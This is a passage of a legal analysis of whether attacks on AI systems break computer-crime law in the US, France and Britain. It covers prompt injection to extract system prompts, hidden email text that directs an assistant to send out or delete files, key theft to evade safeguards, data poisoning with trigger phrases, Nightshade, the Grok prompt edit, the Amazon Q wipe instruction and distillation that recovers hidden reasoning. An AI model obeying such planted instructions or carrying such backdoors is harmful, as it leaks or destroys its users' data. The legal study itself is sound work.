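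The public website defence was weaker. OpenEvidence let the public ask two questions a week, answered by a less thoroughly trained model, and gave only registered health professionals unlimited questions and the best model. A public visitor would have needed about three months to make two dozen attempts. Mullie therefore used a service that was not open to everyone, and he got it by entering a number that was not his. Whether lying on a registration form amounts to passing a closed gate is a real question under *Van Buren*, but it is separate from whether prompt injection is unauthorised access.

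OpenEvidence's best CFAA claim may have been that Pathway tried to use the platform again after OpenEvidence's lawyers sent it a cease-and-desist letter on 19 December 2024. OpenEvidence alleged that this happened while engineers were still blocking the accounts. Pathway's lawyers cited *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision, for the rule that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough for liability. The court also held Power liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it in writing to stop. The decision does not bind a court in Massachusetts, but it is unfavourable to a defendant who has ignored such a letter.

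OpenEvidence had also sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Pathway found support in a 2024 conclusion by the head of the US Copyright Office that this ban does not inhibit researchers who try to get round a model's safeguards by "adversarial prompting". According to Pathway, the reason was that adversarial prompts are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The conclusion does not govern the CFAA, but the two statutes raise a similar question about what counts as a barrier to access, and the conclusion is consistent with the view that a model's refusal is not one.

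| Defendant | Filed | Court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | February 2025 | Massachusetts | Dropped in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway |
| Veracity Health | June 2025 | Northern California | Settled; reported to the court in October 2025 |
| Doximity | June 2025 | Massachusetts | Settled in October 2026 |

OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case without prejudice, so it could sue again, and said it would still press the allegations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled its suit against Veracity, which concerned similar conduct, but Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) did not report the terms.

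The Doximity case went furthest. OpenEvidence accused Doximity, which runs a platform for doctors, of using prompt injection to steal its trade secrets. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* quotes OpenEvidence's lawyer, Stephen Broome, as saying it was "well-established" that the CFAA and trade secrets law protect underlying computer code. Doximity moved to dismiss in September 2025, complaining that its rival was trying to "use the courts to stifle fair competition", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al*.

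On 22 January 2026 the court ruled on the motions to dismiss. Doximity's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to the company's accounts, records that the judge dismissed OpenEvidence's claim for trespass to chattels, an old civil wrong that covers interference with another person's belongings, and let its other claims go ahead. The CFAA claim was probably one of them, since Broome had relied on it from the start. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling would mean only that OpenEvidence had described a plausible violation. The allegations were never tested at trial, and *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported a settlement on 20 October.

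### Microsoft and the stolen keys

Microsoft had a much easier access claim in December 2024, when it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they collected API keys belonging to customers of its Azure OpenAI service. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends with each request to show who is paying. According to Microsoft, the group used the keys to enter the service, sold access to others and supplied a tool for making images that the service's safeguards were supposed to block. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

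Using somebody else's key is unauthorised access on any reading of *Van Buren*. Microsoft had issued each key to a particular customer, so the defendants were like a thief who guesses a PIN. Evading the safeguards made their conduct look worse, but the CFAA claim did not depend on it. If they had bought subscriptions in their own names and only jailbroken the model, Microsoft would have had to persuade the court that a safeguard counts as a gate under *Van Buren*.

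The identification number in the Pathway case falls somewhere between the two. It stands for a particular person, as a key does, but it is not secret, because the US government publishes these numbers in a searchable register. Anyone could therefore answer the question OpenEvidence used to check a fact about its users.

### The same conduct in France and Britain

French prosecutors would not have to prove that a defendant bypassed a technical barrier, because article 323-1 depends on the wishes of the system holder. Technical permissions therefore did not protect the network administrator who read his colleagues' email. In 2015 France's highest criminal court upheld the conviction of Olivier Laurelli, a blogger who had found a health agency's internal documents through a search engine. The agency had left them unprotected by mistake, but Laurelli kept browsing after seeing a login page that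 showed the area was meant to be private.

The bank's customer resembles Laurelli because she learns from the assistant's refusal, as he did from the login page, that the material is meant to be confidential, and she carries on. Her lawyer would reply that she never left the chat, which the bank invites her to use for as long as she likes. Criminal statutes must be interpreted strictly, which gives that argument some force, so prosecutors might prefer to charge her with data extraction under article 323-3. The stranger who used hidden text is in a worse position, because the firm never gave him access to its files. Article 323-1 does not specify a method of entry, and article 323-7 punishes attempts with the same penalties.

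British law is the harshest on the bank's customer. Under the Computer Misuse Act, having data displayed on a screen counts as access, and authorisation means consent to access "of the kind in question". In 1999 the House of Lords applied those words to an American Express employee who was allowed to view the accounts assigned to her but had looked at others. It held that permission to see some data is not permission to see other data of the same sort. The customer's permission to chat about mortgages is therefore unlikely to cover the system prompt.

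The British offence does not require success either. A person commits it by making a computer perform any function with the necessary intent and knowledge. Every message the customer sends makes the computer perform a function, so she could be guilty even if the assistant refused all her requests. Pathway's argument that it had obtained nothing would not have been a defence to a charge under section 1. The knowledge requirement is the main protection for people who are merely curious. A prosecutor would have to prove that the customer knew the bank did not consent, which is difficult if she asked once but fairly easy if she had already tried eleven times and then disguised her request as a question about mortgages.

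The stranger who emailed the office manager would have little defence in a British court. His email caused a computer to perform a function, he meant to secure access to the firm's files, and he knew he had no permission. Section 1 does not require him to connect to the firm's computer himself, or even to have a particular firm in mind, so sending the same email to a thousand people would not be a defence.

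## Is corrupting a model's data or instructions a form of damage?

If the stranger who hid an instruction in an email had told the office manager's assistant to wipe the contracts folder instead of sending it to him, he would have obtained no information. Section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA would not apply, but the Act's damage offence would fit his conduct well. The offence fits nearly as well when an employee secretly rewrites a chatbot's system prompt. It is a doubtful fit when someone leaves misleading text on a public website for an AI developer to collect, and a poor fit when someone changes only what a machine sees, for example by putting stickers on a road sign.

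### Permission for the particular damage

The damage offence, section 1030(a)(5)(A), requires a transmission and an intentional impairment that the defendant was not authorised to cause, but it does not require unauthorised entry. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *15.27 Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, gives the Act's definition of damage because the everyday meaning could be broader and confuse jurors.

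Michael Thomas's appeal concerned the requirement that the damage be unauthorised. He ran IT operations at ClickMotive, a web hosting company, and could change any setting on its network. After the company fired his friend, he spent a weekend deleting 625 backup files, diverting executives' emails to himself and changing a setting so that staff would lose remote access the next time the system was restarted. Repairs cost over $130,000. Thomas argued that he had permission to cause damage, because his job required him to delete files and take systems offline, and those acts count as damage under the Act's broad definition.

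In *United States of America v. Michael Thomas* (2017), the Fifth Circuit upheld Thomas's conviction because he had no permission for "that particular act of damage". The court explained that "without authorization" describes outsiders in the access offences because a separate phrase covers insiders who exceed their permission. The damage offence has only one phrase, which applies to the damage itself, so it covers strangers as well as employees who are allowed to delete some things but not others. The Third Circuit (2025) holds that employees have authorised access when their employer permits them to use the computer. On that approach, Thomas could log in lawfully and still commit a crime by causing damage without permission.

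ClickMotive had no specific policy on deleting backups, and the judges relied on the "expected norms of intended use". That standard is useful for AI companies because few of them can have a written rule for every change to a dataset or prompt.

Courts disagree about how severe an impairment must be to count as damage. The Fifth Circuit left open whether damage requires any harm. It cited a New York decision, whose test is whether a system no longer works as it did and "has an unwanted characteristic", and a Florida decision that requires some loss of completeness or usability. According to Foley & Lardner's *Press Delete, Go Directly to Jail?*, prosecutors in the trial of an employee named Zeng argued that deliberately deleting any information was enough, even if it was worthless to the employer. The New York test suits AI best, since a corrupted model usually keeps running. In *Van Buren*,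 the Supreme Court said damage and loss concern "technological harms" such as corrupted files, which suggests that an embarrassing answer from a chatbot is not damage in itself.

Under section 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, British prosecutors need not prove a transmission and can prove recklessness instead of intent. Article 323-3 of the French Penal Code, in the chapter *Des atteintes aux systèmes de traitement automatisé de données*, punishes fraudulent tampering with data whether or not it impairs the system.

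### Stickers on a stop sign

An image classifier scores each possible label and picks the one with the highest score. Someone who has the classifier, or a similar one, can calculate which small changes to a picture will raise the score of a wrong label. Researchers who put such changes on a stop sign as stickers got a classifier to read it as a speed limit sign. The stickers did not change the classifier, which would have read the next unaltered sign correctly.

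Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, imagined the founder of a driverless car company putting such markings on signs near a rival's plant. One of the rival's cars then misses a stop sign, and someone is hurt. In their view, a prosecutor could argue that the founder caused the sign to transmit information to the car, and could cite *Mitra*, in which judges applied the Act to a man who had jammed a police and emergency radio system. The defence could argue that the founder bypassed no security, that small changes to the visible world are hardly a transmission, and that the car's detector suffered no unauthorised damage. Calo and colleagues concluded that it was unclear which side was right.

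Later papers disagreed on this question. Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018), in *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, thought that prosecutors could treat the stickers as transmitted code. They said the same of an altered cheque that a bank's software reads as a larger sum, and counted the bank's lost money as the damage, although the Act defines damage and loss separately. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, took the opposite view of what they called evasion attacks, reasoning that the attacker merely gets a wrong answer and nothing is corrupted or deleted. But they were considering a paying customer who sends odd pictures to an image recognition service, not a saboteur who places stickers at a junction.

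The 2020 view seems the better reading of "integrity". The car's camera accurately recorded a sign with stickers on it, and the car's program ran as built. A prosecutor would reply that the car is a system too, and that a car which drives through stop signs has lost its integrity in the sense that matters to its owner. The rule of lenity favours the defence, and so does the difficulty of limiting the prosecutor's reading. Calo and colleagues pointed out that a shoplifter whose make-up fools a store's facial recognition has done much the same thing as the founder, and so has a traveller who wears it past an airport camera. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) raised the same problem in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, using the example of sunglasses.

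The founder would face more legal risk in Europe. In France he has made the car's system give false results, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "fausser" in article 323-2. In Britain he has arguably done an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, intending to impair its operation. But this broader wording does not distinguish the stickers from the make-up any better. A saboteur who causes a crash also commits ordinary crimes against the people he hurts, so prosecutors have little need to stretch a computer offence to cover him.

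### Cotton yarn in an air monitor

A Chinese court has treated falsifying sensor readings as a computer crime. In early 2016, environmental officials in the Chang'an district of Xi'an got into a national air-quality station and stuffed cotton yarn into the inlet of its sampling equipment. The yarn filtered the air before the instruments measured it, and the station automatically sent the falsely low pollution readings to the national monitoring centre. In 2017 a court in Xi'an convicted the officials of damaging a computer information system and gave them prison sentences of up to one year and ten months. The Supreme People's Court later designated the judgment Guiding Case 104.

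The instruments had correctly measured the air that reached them, but the court still found damage because the system existed to report on the air outside and its data had become seriously distorted. An American prosecutor would need the same argument about the car. That argument is hard to reconcile with the view of 于 and 宋 that only serious harm to a system's normal operation should count as damage, unless false readings are such harm.

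The case is a weaker precedent for AI than it looks, because a judicial interpretation on pollution crimes, in force since January 2017, treats interfering with sampling as this offence if it seriously distorts the monitoring data. No such rule exists for road signs. The yarn was also inside the equipment, whereas the stickers never touched the car. The founder is more like an official who sprays mist around the station to clean the nearby air.

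### The findings of 2020 after *Van Buren*

Siva Kumar and colleagues reviewed the main attacks on AI systems in 2020, when appeals courts still disagreed about whether breaking a computer's terms of use could be unauthorised access. The table gives their answers but leaves out attacks that only extract information, which they thought caused no damage.

| Attack | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
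|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion: an altered input gets a wrong answer | No | No | No |
| Poisoning: bad examples enter the training data | No | Possible | Yes |
| Reprogramming: special queries make a model do a different job | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain: a tampered model reaches people who download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Flaws in the software under the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and in 2021 it did. The answers under the broad reading, which depended on terms of service, are therefore much weaker, although the Court did not decide whether a written rule can ever make access unauthorized. The ruling also weakens the 2018 paper's suggestion that a company's terms could cover gaps in the Act. It did not change the elements of the damage offence, which is now the main legal basis for acting against poisoning.

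Siva Kumar and colleagues' view that reprogramming a model damages it seems wrong. Their example was an experiment in which special queries made an image classifier count squares, which they thought impaired the system's integrity. But the queries did not change the classifier, and neither does an altered X-ray that causes a wrong diagnosis, which they did not consider damage. To be consistent, neither attack should count as damage. A jailbreak should be treated the same way, because it also leaves the model unchanged for the next user.

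### Poisoned text on the open web

Poisoning, by contrast, changes the model, because bad examples in the training data alter its weights. In an experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues discussed in 2018, researchers poisoned a healthcare dataset, which changed the recommended drug dosages for a tenth of the patients by 359%.

The 2020 analysis assumes that the attacker sends bad data to a service that learns from its users. The question of damage is harder if the attacker never sends anything to the developer. Suppose a man fills his own website with programming examples in which an invented phrase always comes with a hidden security flaw. Six months later, a developer's crawler, a program that copies web pages, collects them. The developer trains a coding model on the copies, and the model writes the flaw into software whenever the phrase appears.

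The man's server transmitted the text when it answered the crawler's request, and the word "causes" is probably broad enough to cover that. The developer did not consent to sabotage by choosing to collect public text, just as the owner of a mail server does not consent to a flood of emails meant to disrupt it. The invented phrase is good evidence of intent because it has no other use.

Impairment is the harder element to prove. If the developer trained the model from scratch on the poisoned text, the model never worked properly, so the text did not make it work worse than before. A prosecutor would have to compare it with the model that the developer would have had without the man's examples. Proving impairment is easier when the developer trains an existing model further on the text, because the previous version provides a baseline. Her lawyers could argue instead that the man impaired the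 training dataset, but his examples left everything else in it intact.

The intent requirement protects most people who post nonsense online. In May 2024, Google's AI-generated search answers suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old Reddit joke whose writer had no idea that such a system would exist. The law is less clear when companies ask the public to teach their models. Calo and colleagues imagined a lender that invites people to rate behaviour as risky or cautious, and teenagers who submit thousands of skateboarding pictures marked cautious so that a skateboarder gets a loan. The teenagers may have planted a flaw, or they may simply have played a badly designed game. In 2016 users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist remarks, and the company withdrew it within a day. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked when harmless inputs to such a system become malicious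 and at what point the system is damaged, but the Act does not settle either question.

### Nightshade and the scraper

In January 2024, Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool artists can use to poison their own pictures. It alters an image's pixels slightly, so that people still see a cow in a field, for instance, but a model in training picks up the features of a leather handbag. A model trained on enough of these images starts to draw handbags when users ask for cows. The researchers want to make it more expensive to train on images without permission, so that developers will pay for licences.

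Some critics regard this as sabotage, and the artist does intend the model to go wrong. The Act has no exception for victims who took something they should not have. Similarly, a man who laces his own lunch to punish an office thief can face charges.

But the artist has a better case than the man with the coding examples. She publishes the picture for people to look at, it looks the way she wants, and she has no duty to make it useful for training. The developer alone decides to copy it and train a model on it. If her website forbids scraping or warns that she has treated the images, the developer has also ignored a notice, and heeding it would have prevented the harm. A court could find that the developer caused its own damage, or that the artist did not cause a transmission by leaving a picture on her website. The rule of lenity also favors her.

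The developer would also have reasons not to sue. It would usually need to trace at least $5,000 in losses to this artist's pictures, which might be a few dozen among millions. It would also have to explain in open court how it obtained them. No developer is known to have sued over Nightshade.

People who distribute the tool face more legal risk in France. They could fall under article 323-3-1 of the French Penal Code, the tool-supply offence that prosecutors used in the case over the pharmacists' software. The article exempts people with a legitimate reason, such as research or computer security, so university researchers have a good claim to the exemption. They might not need it, because article 323-3 punishes fraudulently introducing data into a system, and here the scraper brings the data in.

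### An employee rewrites the prompt

A system prompt is stored text, so an employee who changes it without permission has altered data in the ordinary sense. The model still works as built, but it now follows instructions the company did not authorize.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began telling X users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI did not name the person or announce legal action. It began publishing Grok's prompts and promised further checks and a 24-hour monitoring team.

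If xAI's account is right, the *Thomas* decision covers most of the case. The employee could not rely on the fact that his job included editing prompts, because he lacked permission for this edit, and evading the review suggests that he knew it. Arguing that he meant to improve Grok would be a poor defence if damage means any deliberate impairment, but a better one if it requires harm. His best defence would be that somebody with authority over Grok had approved the change. The damage would then be authorised, as in the case about X's algorithm, where the system holder made the change itself. The offence would be a misdemeanour unless the change caused one of the harms listed in the Act.

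The chief accountant of a French chamber of commerce, in Le Puy-en-Velay, used a software utility to correct a few mistaken entries that the accounting system had already recorded as final. The Cour de cassation (1999) upheld his conviction under article 323-3 and his fine of 10,000 francs. It held that the offence does not require an intention to harm and that people with a right of access can commit it. It was enough that accounting rules prohibited the changes.

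This seems to conflict with the pharmacy ruling, in which the Cour de cassation (2020) protected people who may modify data and do not hide their deletions from other users, but the cases differ in timing. The pharmacists' software erased sales before the accounts closed, while the accountant changed entries after they had become final. A company could argue that its review process makes an approved prompt final in the same way. However, the accountant broke rules set by law, whereas the xAI employee broke a company policy, and a court construing the law strictly might limit the 1999 ruling to breaches of legal rules. If the employee hid the edit from colleagues, though, he would lose the protection of the 2020 ruling.

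In a similar incident, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of an AI model, then brought a civil claim against him in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The company said he had tampered with code, but denied online rumours that the sabotage had affected 8,000 processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. The Haidian district court accepted the case in November 2024, and no judgment appears to be public. This kind of sabotage is easier to prove as damage than poisoned web text, because a company can compare the altered code with the original and repeat the training run.

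### An order to delete files

Deleting someone's files impairs their availability on any reading of the Act. The hidden text instructing the assistant to delete them is information, and in plain English it is also a command. Whether the stranger gained "access" through the assistant would be a difficult question if he had stolen the files, but it does not matter here. His lawyer might say that the assistant had the office manager's permission to delete things, but she let it tidy her inbox and gave the stranger no permission to delete her contracts.

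The sender of the email could also blame the office manager's assistant for obeying him. Davis Lu, a software developer for a company based in Ohio, planted code that would lock out every user if his name disappeared from the company directory. The code ran when his employer dismissed him in 2019. A jury convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison in August 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. Lu's victims set off the damage through routine actions, as the assistant does when it reads the email. Unlike Lu's code, which would have run every time, an assistant may ignore the text. However, section 1030(b) also makes a failed attempt a crime.

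In July 2025 an outsider inserted an instruction into a public release of Amazon's coding assistant, Q, telling it to wipe users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a formatting error kept the instruction from running and that no customer lost anything. If it had run, the number of computers damaged would have mattered, because damage to ten or more is one of the listed harms that raise the maximum sentence. Victims could not have sued on that basis alone, however, because the Act, as published on govinfo, leaves it out of the harms that support a private claim.

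Website owners who dislike AI agents may be tempted to plant orders like this as a trap. They could argue, as the artist could, that nobody asked the agent to come, but their argument would be much weaker. Nightshade spoils only a model that somebody has trained on the artist's pictures, while an order to delete files destroys the property of a user who may never have heard of the website.

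## Is copying a model through its answers a computer crime?

Copying a model by questioning it deletes nothing and leaves the original working as before, so it is not damage under the CFAA. That leaves the access offences, which cover a copier who uses stolen credentials, but probably not a paying customer who breaks a promise not to train a rival model. The Chinese developers that OpenAI and Anthropic accuse of copying their models fall somewhere between these two cases.

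### How copying works

Suppose a lender's website scores applicants with a secret formula that starts at 10, adds 2 for each $10,000 of income and subtracts 3 for each $10,000 of debt. A rival enters an applicant with no income and no debt and gets 10. He adds $10,000 of income and gets 12, then replaces the income with $10,000 of debt and gets 7. He has worked out the whole formula from three queries.

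This is called model extraction, and it also works on much more complicated models. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers copied neural networks that Microsoft, IBM, Google and others ran as online services. The copies were more than 80% accurate, and the attack cost less than $3.

A copier can imitate a language model by collecting a large number of questions and the model's answers, then training a second model to answer in the same way. This is called distillation, and developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The second model behaves like the first on the kinds of question it saw in training, but it has different weights. The copier has no practical way of calculating all of the first model's billions of weights from its answers. Copiers especially want the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because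 a model trained on it learns how to reach an answer as well as what the answer is.

### Public profiles and paid answers

A developer might open an account in its own name, pay the listed price, ask a million questions and train a competing model on the answers. This would usually break its contract, because most AI companies' terms forbid it while letting customers use the answers for almost anything else. But that rule restricts what the developer does with the answers, and purpose is irrelevant under the gates test.

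Siva Kumar and colleagues also concluded in 2020 that copying a model through its answers is not a violation under the narrow reading that the Supreme Court later adopted, because the copier does not bypass any technical barrier. Under the broad reading, they thought a violation was possible because terms of service often forbid reverse engineering, but they doubted that a court would punish someone for drawing inferences from legitimate answers.

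The best-known American case on automated copying is *hiQ v. LinkedIn*. hiQ Labs, an analytics company, collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. LinkedIn told it in writing to stop and blocked its computers. In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary order requiring LinkedIn to let hiQ continue. The judges thought that "without authorization" probably does not apply to pages anyone can view without logging in, because viewing them requires no permission that a letter could withdraw.

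Unlike LinkedIn's public pages, a paid AI service answers only requests that carry an API key or come from a logged-in account, so its owner decides whom to admit. A free chatbot that answers anyone is closer to those public pages. The honest developer gains little from *hiQ* and doesn't need it, since the AI company gave it an account. The case helps a company even less if the service refuses to admit it.

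### 151 million exchanges

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had some evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had distilled its models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both made wider accusations early in 2026. The detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accuses three laboratories of having over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger numbers.

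| Developer | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | None | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

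Anthropic's count of Alibaba's exchanges grew quickly. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had earlier told US lawmakers of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. For that and the later figure both to be right, either Alibaba averaged more than 2 million exchanges a day after 5 June, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to it. Either is possible, since Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million a day.

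Anthropic attributed the traffic, in some cases to particular researchers, by matching network addresses, payment methods and request data. Outsiders cannot check this, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, but the US government supports the general accusation. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The advisory lists which American models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The officials said the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026).

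A count of exchanges does not show how many ended up in training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' questions to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the answers for training. By that account, part of the traffic was Moonshot reselling Claude to its customers.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. The Chinese embassy had called the White House's similar claims in April "pure slander", as PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports. China's commerce ministry called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). At least under the CFAA, the ministry's legal objection is stronger than one would expect from the size of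 the numbers.

### Whom the gate keeps out

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. This rule restricts who may use Claude, so it fits the gates test much better than the ban on training rival models, which restricts the purposes for which people may use it. If Anthropic refuses DeepSeek any account, it does not matter that DeepSeek asked only ordinary questions.

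DeepSeek's lawyers would reply that the gate is mainly a written policy, and that *Van Buren* left open whether a written policy can close one. Anthropic could point to its location checks, identity checks and account bans. A check on a request's apparent location is easy to evade, but unlike a model's refusal to answer, it separates people the company admits from people it doesn't.

A false name alone is weaker evidence. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that researchers could open fake profiles on job sites, against the sites' terms, without violating the CFAA. But those sites would have accepted almost anyone, while a distiller who hides that he is in China gets an account he would otherwise have been refused. Fake accounts were also a problem for hiQ after its victory. When it settled with LinkedIn in December 2022, it accepted a $500,000 judgment. It also agreed that LinkedIn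 could establish CFAA liability over fake accounts used to reach password-protected pages, though the agreement binds no other court.

Opening many accounts should not matter if the AI company would have allowed one, because each account gives access to the same model. Opening a new account matters more after a ban. Anthropic describes reseller networks that replace each account it closes with a new one, including a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. A company that returns under a new name after its ban resembles Power Ventures, which kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

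Using stolen credentials removes most of the doubt about whether copying a model is a computer crime. Anthropic says the resellers use stolen API keys belonging to legitimate customers, as the group that Microsoft sued in 2024 allegedly did. But a laboratory that bought access from a reseller would say that the reseller committed the crime, and prosecutors would need to prove that the laboratory knew about it. Prosecution would be harder still if a laboratory only bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, as Anthropic alleges the Chinese company SenseTime did, because the laboratory would not have accessed Anthropic's systems.

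Copying hidden reasoning raises a separate question. Claude returns an encrypted reference to its full reasoning instead of the text, and Anthropic's servers use the reference to find the reasoning when the conversation continues. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. This resembles stealing a system prompt by prompt injection, but Anthropic's case is stronger because it protected the reasoning with encryption as well as with an instruction to the model. The laboratories could answer that the reasoning was part of the response to a question they asked from an account entitled to ask it.

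### The price of engineers' time

A company that sues under the CFAA can count its response costs toward the $5,000 loss threshold, but it can count lost revenue only if an interruption of service caused the loss. Claude kept running, so Anthropic could not count revenue from customers who moved to a cheaper copy. It also could not count the research money that the copiers saved, because the Act's definition of loss does not cover their gain.

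Paying engineers to trace thousands of accounts will quickly cost a company more than $5,000, but it must tie their hours to the defendant's unlawful access. In 2024 a Delaware jury found that Booking.com had violated the CFAA by getting a third party to access part of the airline Ryanair's website, and put the loss at exactly $5,000. The judge overturned the verdict in January 2025 because Ryanair had not proved that much loss. An AI company that builds general defences against all distillers could also struggle to prove that any one of them caused that much loss.

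The value of the copied material matters more in a criminal case. A prosecutor who charges someone with obtaining information without authorisation does not have to prove any loss, and the maximum sentence can be higher if the information is valuable.

### Permission to take

California's CDAFA gives AI companies a better claim, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco. One of its offences applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and "without permission takes, copies, or makes use of" its data. The Ninth Circuit held in 2015 that this offence does not require unauthorised access, so a customer with a valid account can commit it by taking or using data without permission. The CDAFA also lets an owner sue over any damage or loss, with no $5,000 minimum.

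Famous Birthdays, which publishes short biographies of celebrities, sued Passes, an influencer-marketing company, for copying from its website. In September 2025 Consuelo Marshall, a federal judge in Los Angeles, refused to dismiss the CDAFA claim. Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she did so because Famous Birthdays had alleged that Passes acted "without permission" by bypassing technical measures.

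The ruling helps a company whose location checks or account bans a distiller has evaded. It helps less against the honest developer who asked a million questions and bypassed nothing. To apply the law to that developer, a court would have to hold that breaking a written term is enough. That would be a poor rule for a criminal statute, since the company could then change the crime by editing its website. The ruling also only let the claim continue, and Famous Birthdays still had to prove its allegations.

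### What Washington has done instead

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued, prosecuted or sanctioned a Chinese developer over distillation itself. An American judgment would be hard to collect in China, and a trial would require the AI company to disclose how it detects copying.

The government did consider trade restrictions. American companies need a licence to export certain technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had approved adding DeepSeek, but that the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In November the department did list a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba over the suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews,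 2026).

In April 2026, Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill in Congress aimed at this copying, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would order an assessment of foreign extraction attacks on closed American models, create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions and Entity List placement. The group says the bill closes a loophole in chip export controls, because a Chinese developer that cannot buy enough chips to train a strong model can distil an American one. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, and the White House published a memorandum on distillation the next day (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The government's proposed responses include sharing intelligence with AI companies and finding ways to hold foreign entities accountable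 (RTTNews, *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked to China*).

The bill would fill a practical gap by letting officials impose sanctions without proving to a jury that anyone got past an access barrier or caused a loss. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, agrees that the CFAA and trade secrets law are probably inadequate against state-linked copying on this scale. But Maldonado objects that the bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. Maldonado would instead target account fraud combined with systematic extraction, a definition that would exclude the honest developer and fits the accusations against the Chinese laboratories quite well. Maldonado would also make the government publish a summary of its evidence against each company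 on the list.

### Does a model contain its answers?

French law has no loss threshold and does not depend on whether technical barriers block access. In November 2014 Parliament added extracting, holding, copying and transmitting data to article 323-3, partly because ordinary theft law is hard to apply when the owner still has the original. Someone who copies a French developer's model under a false identity, knowing that the developer would have refused them, is probably acting fraudulently.

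The article is hard to apply to distillation because it protects the data that a system contains ("les données qu'il contient"). The lender's formula was already in the lender's system when the rival obtained it by asking three questions. A language model's weights are also in the system, but a distiller obtains only answers, most of which did not exist until he asked.

Prosecutors could argue that the server holds each answer, at least briefly, before sending it. But then every reply from every website would count as extracted data. Strict construction favours the narrower reading, under which a system contains only what someone has stored in it. On that reading, the hidden reasoning would be the best basis for a charge, if the developer's servers store it and the copier recovers it later. The count against X for extracting data has the opposite problem, because the data were plainly in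 the system but the system belonged to X.

The developer's own defences could also raise a question under French law. The American advisory suggests that AI companies secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, and The Next Web points out that an innocent customer could not tell. A developer that did this in France would make its own system give false results and hide the change from a user who relies on them. Under the 2020 pharmacy ruling, that is closer to the offence of distorting a system than anything so far proved about X's feed. The developer could reduce the risk by warning customers in its terms that it may alter answers.

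## Who answers when an AI agent enters a system without permission?

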